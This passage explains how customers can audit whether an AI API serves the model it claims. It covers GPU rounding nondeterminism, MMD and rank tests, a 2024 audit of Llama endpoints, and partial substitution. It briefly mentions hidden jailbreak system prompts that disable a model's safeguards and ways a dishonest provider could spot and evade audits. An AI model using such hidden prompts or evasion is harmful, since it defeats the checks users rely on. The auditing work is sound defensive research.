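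Customers received a configuration other than the intended one, but this was caused by bugs, which Anthropic could not disclose before finding them. The faults at first looked like normal variation in performance. Anthropic needed about a month to tell the two apart, even with the weights, the logs and control of the servers. The task is much harder for a customer who sees only text.

A postmortem also covers only what the developer chooses to investigate and publish. Goldman mentions another wave of complaints in early 2026, after Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, in ways that software developers said made it worse.

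### Products that do not name a base model

Some products are sold under their own brand without naming the underlying model. If the seller makes no claim about that model, replacing it is not substitution, though the buyer also has no reference model to compare it against. A seller does make a false claim if it says it trained its own model but serves someone else's weights.

Companies can also sell automatic model selection as a product. The coding company Cursor offers a Router that assigns each query to a model according to its context, complexity and subject. Early testers saved 30% to 50%, according to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026). A customer who turns on such a router has agreed to varying models but still depends on the seller to report which one answered each query.

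### What version names and response fields can prove

Developers have several ways to tell customers what they are getting. A dated version name, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, is meant to identify one fixed version, whereas the developer can switch an undated name to a different version. The model field in an API response names the model that produced it. Some APIs add a system fingerprint, a short code identifying the server configuration.

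Deprecation notices give customers time to test a replacement. On May 1, GitHub announced in *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026) that its coding assistant Copilot would drop both models on June 1, and suggested a successor for each. For business customers who need longer for security and safety reviews, GitHub (2026) promised to keep GPT-5.3-Codex available for 12 months from its launch.

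All of these are statements by the provider, like the model name that a host sets in its serving software. A provider can change the weights without changing the name or the fingerprint. In the August logs, the model name in the answer's label differed from the one in the metadata, so at least one was wrong, but it was impossible to tell which from the response alone.

The February and August logs were still useful because they went against the provider's interest. A company that wanted to hide a swap would have put the name of the model the user selected in every field. Users therefore have good grounds for a complaint when the names differ, but matching names show only that the provider's statements are consistent.

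## Why the same model gives different outputs

An honest provider often returns two different answers to the same request, usually because of random sampling. But answers can also differ at temperature 0, when the software always takes the most likely token, because the hardware does not always add and round numbers in the same order. Anyone who checks a provider has to allow for this variation, and a dishonest provider can use it to hide small changes.

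### Sampling and rounding

Software samples text using a pseudo-random number generator, and the generator's starting value, called the seed, determines every number it produces. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a fixed seed makes sampled text repeatable only if the model, its input, the sampling settings and the numerical environment also stay the same. Customers of a managed service cannot keep all of these the same. For example, if the software picks "yes" whenever its random number is below the probability of "yes", and the seed produces 0.50, a rounding change that moves the probability from 49% to 51% changes the output from "no" to "yes".

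Rounding depends on order because computers store numbers with limited precision. The common 32-bit format holds about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, whereas the 32-bit format (FP32) keeps 23. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

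A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single internal number. A graphics processor (GPU) splits these products into groups, sums the groups in parallel and combines the subtotals. Changing the grouping can alter the last digits of the result.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

These errors pass through the model's layers to the logits, the scores that the software converts into token probabilities. They rarely change which token ranks first, because the top token is usually far ahead. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions in text from three small models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and a gap of 4 makes the top token 55 times as likely as the second. At about 1% of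 positions, the gap was below 0.1. Moving a BF16 model to another type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063, which is enough to reverse the order of the top two tokens at some of those positions.

Yuan and colleagues show one such reversal. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same model and question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software chose the most likely token both times, so the two answers continued with different words. The gap between the two logits changed by about 0.125, which is a single BF16 rounding step for a logit between 16 and 32.

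Once two answers to the same request differ, the model is continuing two different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling several at once. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

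Long answers are therefore more exposed than short ones. If each token has a probability p of flipping, an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L

Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply a p of roughly 0.003 for BF16 models on different GPU types. At that value, a 100-token answer has a 26% chance of diverging, and a 1,000-token answer has a 95% chance. The formula is approximate. In their tests, the predicted rate was typically 1.5 times the measured rate.

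### What changes the order of the sums

**Batch size.** A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with traffic. For each operation, the serving software selects a kernel (a small GPU program) and its settings. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that this selection depends on quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch, and that two kernels can round the same sum differently. The paper calls a request batch-invariant if its output bits do not depend on the other requests in its batch. Standard serving software does not guarantee this, so the same prompt can get a different answer at a busy hour.

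In most cases, a batch affects a request's output only through its size and shape. In the tests in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the content of neighboring requests never affected the one under test. Xin and colleagues point out that some 8-bit serving is an exception because it uses one scaling factor for the whole batch, so another customer's text can affect the rounding.

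**GPU type.** The matrix circuits in NVIDIA's GPUs add numbers in an order fixed by the hardware, and that order differs between generations. The fastest kernel settings also vary by GPU type. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three types, and the fastest settings were the same on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes.

**Parallel layout.** When a large model runs on several GPUs with tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a sum and the parts are then added, so the number of GPUs affects how the additions are grouped. Batch-invariant kernels do not solve this. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that they reduced a measure of the differences in Qwen3-8B's token probabilities only from 0.0097 to 0.0084. Adding a fixed order for combining results within and between GPUs reduced it to exactly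 zero. Layouts that give each GPU whole layers avoid the problem, and Cankaya found identical outputs with one, two and four GPUs.

**Caching.** Servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Processing 100 tokens together and then 50 one by one groups the sums differently from processing all 150 together, so the output can depend on whether the server still has the beginning of the prompt cached.

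**Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the few specialized sub-networks, called experts, that score highest for it. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one processes the token, and the resulting difference can be much larger than the error itself. The batch also affects the kernel settings for the experts, but different settings don't always change the results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Xin and colleagues found that 18 different settings gave bit-identical results. Hydari and Iqbal also list the load on the experts as a source of variation.

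Updating the software can have a similar effect. Cankaya measured differences of 1% to 5% in a model's internal values between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

None of these causes is random in itself. When Cankaya kept the hardware, software, weights, layout and batch size fixed, repeated runs gave identical bits except with kernels that use atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. One such kernel for integer-quantized weights produced different logprobs for Qwen3 8B on each run, while another kernel for the same weights did not. Cankaya also traced varying results from Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the models whose hosts Moonshot AI checks, to the handling of its 4-bit weights.

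### How large the effect is

In their 2025 study, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most. At temperature 0 in BF16, its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, or nearly three problems. The length of its answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not reason at length before answering, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.92 points. In FP32, each model's accuracy was the same in every configuration.

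The table shows how often an answer's text changed at temperature 0. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH500 is a harder set of 500 problems.

| Source | What varied | Model and test | Answers whose text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Load on the server | Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 37% |
| Xin and colleagues | Load on the server | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K | 60% |
| Cooper and colleagues | GPU type | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 67% |
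| Cooper and colleagues | GPU type | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, GSM8K | 89% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPU type, GPU count and batch size | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | Over 90% |

The wording of an answer is much less stable than its correctness. When Xin and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of load, the text changed on 790 of 1,319 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Numerical variation is therefore unlikely to change the score much on a benchmark with many short problems, but it can on one with 30 long problems run once.

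In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights in BF16 on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. They ran each configuration 50 times, with batches of 2 to 16 requests, and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the variation was small partly because most of the ten tokens have probabilities close to zero, which can hardly change.

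Probabilities between about 20% and 80% varied most. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the conversion to probabilities dampens changes near 0 and 1. With two possible tokens and a gap g between their logits, the leading token has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A shift of 0.063 in the gap between two tokens' logits moves a probability of 50% to 51.6%, but one of 99% only to 99.06%. In the second case, the logprob of the 99% token changes by less than 0.001, while that of the 1% token changes by about 0.06. A checker who compares logprobs should therefore expect the largest differences between runs of the same model on unlikely tokens.

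Fu and colleagues found similar variation on all four processors and, in a separate test of one model family, at sizes from 270 million to 12 billion weights. The variation increased with batch size. Yuan and colleagues found that it decreased, but they compared different GPU setups at each batch size, whereas Fu's team changed the neighboring requests on a single GPU. A checker can't use either result as a general rule for predicting a host's noise from its batch size.

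### Removing the variation

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The developers of the serving program SGLang built on them to add a deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a single test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average; Thinking Machines had reported a 61.5% slowdown for its own version.

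The early kernels were slow because they did not use the optimizations that make batching efficient. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% drop in matrix multiplication speed. In SGLang, one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed down every other request in the batch. With 11 requests running, it cut throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Gond and colleagues propose generating tokens at normal speed, then recomputing them in batches of a fixed shape and discarding any tokens that do not match.

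Newer methods add much less running time. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving, though some of the worst results came from overloaded servers with growing queues. Their system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the few values through which the batch influences kernel selection. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's running time. *CoRun* (2026) similarly pads batches to a repeatable shape.

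A deterministic mode can still give different outputs for the same request. Xin and colleagues tested seeded sampling in SGLang's deterministic mode and found that the output changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. Real traffic routinely mixes sampling methods. Detent avoids this problem by allowing only one, but its outputs match only within one deployment with the same settings.

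Higher precision makes reversals rarer even when the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores weights in 16 bits but computes in 32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition in the model's main matrix operations. Across three GPU types, their version gave identical text in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and differed on one problem in the twelfth.

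A provider can also standardize its hardware. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that runs each request on a declared GPU type with fixed software versions and its own kernels. Every output matched bit for bit in 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, but no outputs matched between an A100 and an H100. The kernels ran matrix operations at 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library, though this doesn't measure performance on a busy server. This setup lets a verifier rerun a request on the same type of GPU and check that the output bytes are equal.

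Cankaya showed in June 2026 that a verifier may need neither special kernels nor the same GPU. The provider runs ordinary software and records the conditions that determine rounding:

- the GPU model;
- the exact weights, in the number format it serves;
- the division of work among GPUs;
- the software versions, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every step.

The verifier then reproduces the rounding with a program that imitates the GPU on an ordinary processor. For Qwen3-4B, the program predicted every intermediate value in the feed-forward blocks (one of the two main parts of each layer) on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention block, the other main part, it matched all 71 million values tested at a length of 4,000 tokens.

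The program does not yet cover kernels that use atomic additions or mixture-of-experts models, a group that includes most leading models. Cankaya expects that adding mixture-of-experts models will require no new kinds of arithmetic. For an ordinary customer, the larger obstacle is that the provider has to keep and disclose these records.

### Exact matching and tolerance

Without such records, a checker who requires identical text will accuse honest providers. A provider running Llama-3.1-70B could load the right weights, set the temperature to 0 and still give different text on more than a third of GSM8K problems because its server was busier than the checker's. Exact comparison also flags changes that few providers promise to avoid, such as a move to newer GPUs.

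The alternative is to allow some difference in the logprobs. Suppose an honest host's logprobs differ from the checker's by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.06, and mild quantization adds independent errors of 0.03. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The errors combine to

√(0.06² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.067

A single token reveals almost nothing about such a small increase. If the checker knows that honest noise is exactly 0.06, about 250 independent tokens are enough to catch the quantized host 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. But if honest hosts range from 0.05 to 0.07 because they use different GPUs and software, the quantized host's 0.067 falls within the normal range. More tokens will not help, because they only make the estimate of 0.067 more precise.

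How much quantization a given tolerance would hide depends on the model and the format, and none of the experiments above measured it directly. In Cankaya's comparison of causes, number format and quantization produced the largest differences, followed by the attention software and the GPU type, with batch size and parallel layout among the smallest. This is encouraging for checkers, though mild quantization should be harder to detect than heavy quantization. A checker can also narrow the tolerance by using the same GPU type and serving software as the host, if the host discloses them.

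Cankaya warns that tolerance also lets a dishonest provider blame unexplained differences on noise while modifying its software or running unreported work. DiFR, a method for re-running a provider's outputs, is designed to work despite this noise. Integer arithmetic avoids the noise because the order of addition does not affect an exact integer sum. This is partly why cryptographic proofs often use integer versions of models.

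### Differences in templates and settings

Some differences that look like numerical noise come from the input. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the same question gives the model different tokens on different days. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make up to 37.6% of answers differ between GPUs when the tests ran over two calendar days. They solved the problem by using the same date in every prompt.

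A different template, system prompt or temperature would change the output, and neither deterministic kernels nor higher precision would remove that difference. For an open-weight model, a checker can separate these causes from numerical error by repeating the comparison in FP32 on hardware it controls, using the host's template and settings if it can obtain them. Cooper and colleagues found that FP32 reduced the typical shift between GPU types more than a thousandfold, so any sizable difference that remains comes from the input, the settings or the weights.

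Changing the temperature keeps tokens in the same order of likelihood, as Fu and colleagues note, whereas rounding can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. If the gaps between a host's logprobs all differ from the reference's by the same factor, its temperature setting is a more likely explanation than its hardware. The host may have documented that setting or simply applied its own default, so honest hosts can differ in this way indefinitely. Determinism alone does not solve the statistical problem of distinguishing these differences from a small share of requests being sent to another model.

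## Comparing samples of text with those of a reference model

An auditor who sees only text has to compare many answers at once to judge whether an endpoint matches the reference. Gao and colleagues named this problem model equality testing in 2024, and later researchers have used their test as a standard of comparison. It has four steps:

1. Fix a set of prompts, the sampling settings and a maximum answer length.
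2. Send each prompt several times to the endpoint and several times to the reference.
3. Compute a distance between the two collections of answers.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would normally produce.

The test needs only text from both sides, so the reference can be a local copy or an official API.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It depends on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. If x and x′ are independent answers from the reference, and y and y′ are independent answers from the endpoint, then

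MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E means the average over random draws. The formula compares the similarity of answers within each source with the similarity between the two sources. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose a prompt allows only two one-token answers, "A" and "B". The reference answers "A" 90% of the time and the endpoint 70%. The exact-match kernel is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 if they are not. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two endpoint answers with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. An answer from the reference matches one from the endpoint with probability 0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.66. This gives

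MMD² = 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 · 0.66 = 0.08

The endpoint gives "A" 20 percentage points less often than the reference and "B" 20 points more often, so 0.2² + 0.2² gives the same result. With this kernel, MMD² is always the sum of the squared differences in how often the endpoint and the reference give each answer. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to a model's choices among equivalent software tools.

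An auditor has to estimate the true percentages from samples. With ten answers from each source, two samples from the same reference model differ by 20 points or more about 24% of the time. If the auditor sets the threshold at 30 points, the test wrongly flags an endpoint that serves the reference model in 6% of audits and catches the endpoint in this example in only 39%. With 100 answers from each source, the auditor can lower the threshold to 9 points. The test then wrongly flags an endpoint that serves the reference model in about 4.5% of audits and catches the one in this example in about 98%.

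A real audit combines many prompts and long answers, so no simple formula gives the threshold. Gao and colleagues describe two ways to find it. The first is a simulation in which the auditor repeatedly draws two samples from the reference model and records the MMD between them. The test raises an alarm if the MMD between the endpoint and the reference exceeds 95% of these values, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. This method needs many reference answers. The second is a permutation test, which repeatedly pools the answers already collected, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the MMD. If the endpoint serves the reference model, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are interchangeable, so the MMD for the true grouping should not stand out from the random ones. Both methods had similar power in the experiments.

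### Long answers and the Hamming kernel

Exact matching fails on longer text because two 50-token continuations of a paragraph are almost never identical, even when the same model wrote both, so nearly every comparison scores zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a kernel, related to the Hamming distance between strings, that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" match at two positions out of three. They pad shorter answers to full length.

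In effect, this repeats the one-token calculation at every position. It compares how often each token comes first in an answer, second, and so on, and adds up the squared differences.

The Hamming kernel ignores correlations between tokens at different positions. Suppose one model answers "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability, and another answers "heads tails" or "tails heads" with equal probability. Both words are equally common at both positions in both models, so the Hamming MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. The exact-match kernel would separate them given enough data. But the Hamming kernel is far more useful with small samples of ordinary text. On one set of prompts with ten answers each, it detected 4-bit quantization in 93% of trials, compared with 5% for the exact-match kernel.

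### What the test detects

For their main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. Each test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, with up to 50 tokens per answer and a temperature of 1. The reference was the model at full 32-bit precision. Some altered versions were quantized. Others were watermarked, meaning the software favored certain tokens so that the provider could later recognize its own text.

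The median power was 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Results for individual models varied widely, as this selection shows:

| Reference model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test always detected the 8-bit version of the large Llama-3.1 model but almost never detected the 8-bit version of the small one. For Gemma-2 9B, even the 4-bit version usually passed. An auditor therefore has to measure the test's power on the model in question before treating a pass as evidence that the API serves the claimed precision. The test was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but this matters less because auditors usually accept both.

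Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, and after a single pass through them (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than 50% of the time. This held even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a provider that fine-tunes a model for one purpose can expect measurable changes in its output on other kinds of text.

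These results assume that the auditor can compare tokens. Most APIs return plain text, so the auditor has to compare characters, and each answer contains many more characters than tokens. For Llama-3 8B, comparing characters lowered the test's power to detect 4-bit weights from 93% to 38%, and 8-bit weights from 79% to 30%. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 50 raised power to 100% and 96%, respectively. Using more prompts also helped, as long as the total number of answers grew in proportion.

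Comparing characters also let the researchers test swaps between models with different vocabularies. The test detected every swap between model families in all trials, but it did less well within the Llama family. When the reference was Llama-3.1 70B and the endpoint served Llama-3.1 8B, it detected the swap in only 53% of trials. Passing the test once with ten answers per prompt therefore does not rule out this swap, which would save a provider money.

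### The audit of Llama endpoints in 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four Llama models with 8 or 70 billion weights. They used the Wikipedia prompts for all four models and added programming and chat prompts for the two smaller ones. Each audit on a single set of prompts cost at most a dollar.

Because the companies could reasonably serve either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both versions. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half the tests raised an alarm. They tightened the threshold for models tested on several sets of prompts, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

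Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks AI. If all 31 endpoints had matched their reference models, even one failure would have been unlikely at a 1% false-alarm rate. But a few results were close to the threshold. Amazon's Llama-3 70B failed with alarms in 58% of tests, while Replicate's version of the same model passed with 48%.

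The passes are weaker evidence because, under the audit's strict rule, the test always detected 4-bit weights but detected 8-bit weights in none of the trials for Llama-3 8B and in only 12% for Llama-3.1 8B. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, and all its endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded that company. He did the work in his role at Stanford, and the team did not share the results with any audited provider before publication.

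A failed test shows that the endpoint's text differed from what Meta's weights produced under the auditor's settings, which can happen even if the company didn't substitute another model. In a separate experiment that kept the weights the same but changed the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, the test detected the change in at least 97% of trials. A difference in the prompt template could also cause a failure. For the Llama-3.1 models, the researchers had to infer the companies' template from the number of prompt tokens that the APIs reported.

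The size of the distance gives a rough idea of how serious a failure is. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, is from Llama-3 8B. Perplexity's continuations were also unusually uniform. All three that Gao and colleagues print for one prompt name the same publisher and year, while the reference's vary. A low temperature could cause this uniformity, but it would hardly explain why Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B scored only 6% on the programming problems, against 67% for the full-precision reference.

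A version that differs from the reference is not always worse. The Fireworks endpoint that failed scored 68% on the same problems, about the same as the reference, while Groq's version scored 26%. Across all pairs of versions, the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were. These accuracy figures are rough because they come from 20 problems. Meta's own weights scored 67% at 32 bits and 39% at 16 bits, although the test could hardly distinguish those two versions.

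The audit's results are too old to show what any of these companies serve in late 2026. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while the researchers were still collecting answers, and by October 2024 Together AI had switched to a different template for Llama-3.1.

### Ranking each answer among local ones

The MMD test has to send the same prompt to the endpoint repeatedly, because one term of the formula compares the endpoint's answers with one another. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and generates many answers to it with a local copy of the model. The test then checks whether the endpoint's answer looks typical of the local answers.

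To compare the samples, the auditor gives each answer a single score. At every position, the local model ranks its whole vocabulary from the most to the least likely next token, and the auditor records the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. An answer whose four tokens had ranks 1, 1, 4 and 2 would score (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 4 = 0.52. The endpoint doesn't have to return probabilities, since the local model supplies the ranks.

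Zhu and colleagues compared five candidate scores, including the answer's log probability, and chose the average log rank because it best separated a model's answers from those of its altered versions.

Next, the auditor places the endpoint's answer among the m local answers to the same prompt:

r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U · number with an equal score) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 of 100 local answers score lower, 5 score the same and U is 0.4, then r is 0.64. When the endpoint serves the same model with the same settings, its answer is one more draw from the local distribution, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten values should fall into each tenth of that range. A model whose answers are improbable under the local copy produces too many values near 1, and one that picks the most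 likely tokens too often produces too many near 0.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the values are from this even spread. The auditor sorts the n values from smallest to largest, calls them r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, and computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th value would fall if the values were evenly spaced. With 100 prompts, typical gaps of 0.05 give a statistic of about 0.25, and gaps of 0.1 give about 1. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.46, so only the gaps of 0.1 would raise an alarm.

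### How the two tests compare

Zhu and colleagues limited each test to 100 requests to the endpoint. For the rank test, they sent one request for each of 100 prompts and generated 100 answers per prompt locally. For the MMD test, they sent 10 requests for each of 10 prompts. Answers were at most 30 tokens long, at a temperature of 0.5.

In each scenario, the simulated provider sent a share of requests to an altered model. The table shows power averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%, so it understates how well each test detects a complete swap. A test that raised alarms at random in 5% of audits would score 0.05.

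| Hidden change | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Both tests reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to switch off a model's safeguards, and the rank test did better than the MMD test in all six cases. The rank test also had higher power against fine-tuned models, including ones trained on harmful answers, and in comparisons among five different models. Both tests were poor at detecting 8-bit weights. The rank test's advantage depends on the prompts. In the four quantization cases that were detectable, it beat the MMD test every time on mathematics problems but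 only twice on programming tasks.

The comparison puts the MMD test at some disadvantage. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and 250 requests, and found that fewer prompts reduce the test's power. The rank test also uses more information, including the local model's ordering of the vocabulary and 10,000 locally generated answers. An auditor with the weights and a powerful enough computer can get this information without paying more API fees. An auditor of a closed model can't run the rank test, which needs a local copy, but can use the MMD test to compare a reseller with the official API.

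On live services, the two tests mostly gave the same results. Both flagged Llama-3.2-3B at the hosts Nebius and Novita as different from the local copy in at least 94% of trials. Their results differed for Mistral-7B at Hugging Face, where the MMD test raised an alarm in every trial and the rank test in 19%. Hugging Face was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position, so the Hamming kernel counted few matches. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test raised an alarm in 21% of trials.

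When Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on a different type of GPU, the MMD test raised a false alarm in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%. The intended rate for both was 5%, so an auditor should calibrate the threshold on more than one type of hardware.

Wang and colleagues later ran both tests on 36 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. Both tests told the models apart in all 630 pairings. When each model was compared with itself, the rank test raised two false alarms in 36 trials and the MMD test raised none. This difference doesn't favor either test, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about two on average and none about one time in six. When an honest provider added its own system prompt, the MMD test raised false alarms 67% of the time and the rank test 53%.

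Neither test can confirm that the claimed model wrote a particular answer. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the tests check whether answers are consistent with the reference model's distribution and do not use the random seed that generated each answer.

### Why the prompts should look ordinary

The MMD test's Wikipedia prompts are easy to recognize, so a dishonest provider could reserve the real model for them. They all begin with the same unusual instruction to continue a paragraph and output nothing else, and the test sends each one about ten times. Many hosts already look for repeated prompts to reuse stored computations, and could use the same mechanism to spot an audit.

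The rank test is harder to spot because it never repeats a prompt. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, so each request resembles normal traffic. An auditor can instead use prompts from a company's own work, which also tests the endpoint on the tasks that matter to that company. The MMD test can use such prompts too, but still has to send each one at least twice.

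Even with naturally worded prompts, a hundred requests from one new account, all at the same temperature and limited to 30 tokens, could stand out. An auditor can spread the requests over time and across accounts, and mix them with requests from real work. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider could use the real model only for prompts on which the substitute would probably produce unusual ranks.

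Concealment also helps little if the substitute answers too few requests to shift the overall distribution. In *API-TAIL*'s main comparison, which allowed 200 requests, adapted versions of both tests had zero power against 10% substitution, with thresholds adjusted to tolerate honest differences in settings.

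## Detecting a provider that swaps only some requests

When a provider sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model, the auditor needs more queries to detect the swap because nine in ten answers are genuine. The number of extra queries depends on the share ρ of requests that the provider swaps and on how recognizable the substitute's answers are.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Call any sign that a different model wrote an answer a tell, and let q be the probability that a swapped answer contains one. Suppose for the moment that genuine answers never do. One query then exposes the provider with probability ρq. If the provider picks requests at random, m queries all miss with probability

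(1 − ρq)^m

To keep the miss rate at δ, the auditor needs about

m ≈ ln(1/δ) / (ρq)

queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* applies this formula to quantization. The researchers asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights for 16 random zeros and ones, and found tells in 42% of the answers from its 4-bit version. If a host uses that version for 10% of requests and the auditor accepts a 5% miss rate, then

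m ≈ ln(20) / (0.1 · 0.42) ≈ 72

Six queries would be enough to catch a host that used it for every request.

The number of queries needed also depends on the prompt. With a prompt for a single number from 1 to 100 instead, only 6% of the 4-bit answers contained a tell, hardly more than for the 16-bit version. Larger models were easier to check. With the random-bit prompt and a stricter analysis that ignored length and formatting, the tell rate rose from 35% at 0.6 billion weights to 100% at 4 billion, which lowers the number of queries needed to 30.

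### When honest answers contain tells

Genuine answers sometimes look odd too. In the quantization example, the limit for a tell was set so that about 5% of genuine answers would count as one. At that rate, 97.5% of 72-query audits of an honest host would turn up at least one tell, so an auditor cannot raise an alarm at the first one.

The auditor can count tells instead. An honest host produces them in 5% of answers, and a host that swaps one request in ten produces them in

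0.9 · 5% + 0.1 · 42% = 8.7%

With 72 queries, the auditor must see at least eight tells before flagging a host to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. At that threshold, the auditor catches the dishonest host only 29% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time takes about 500 queries.

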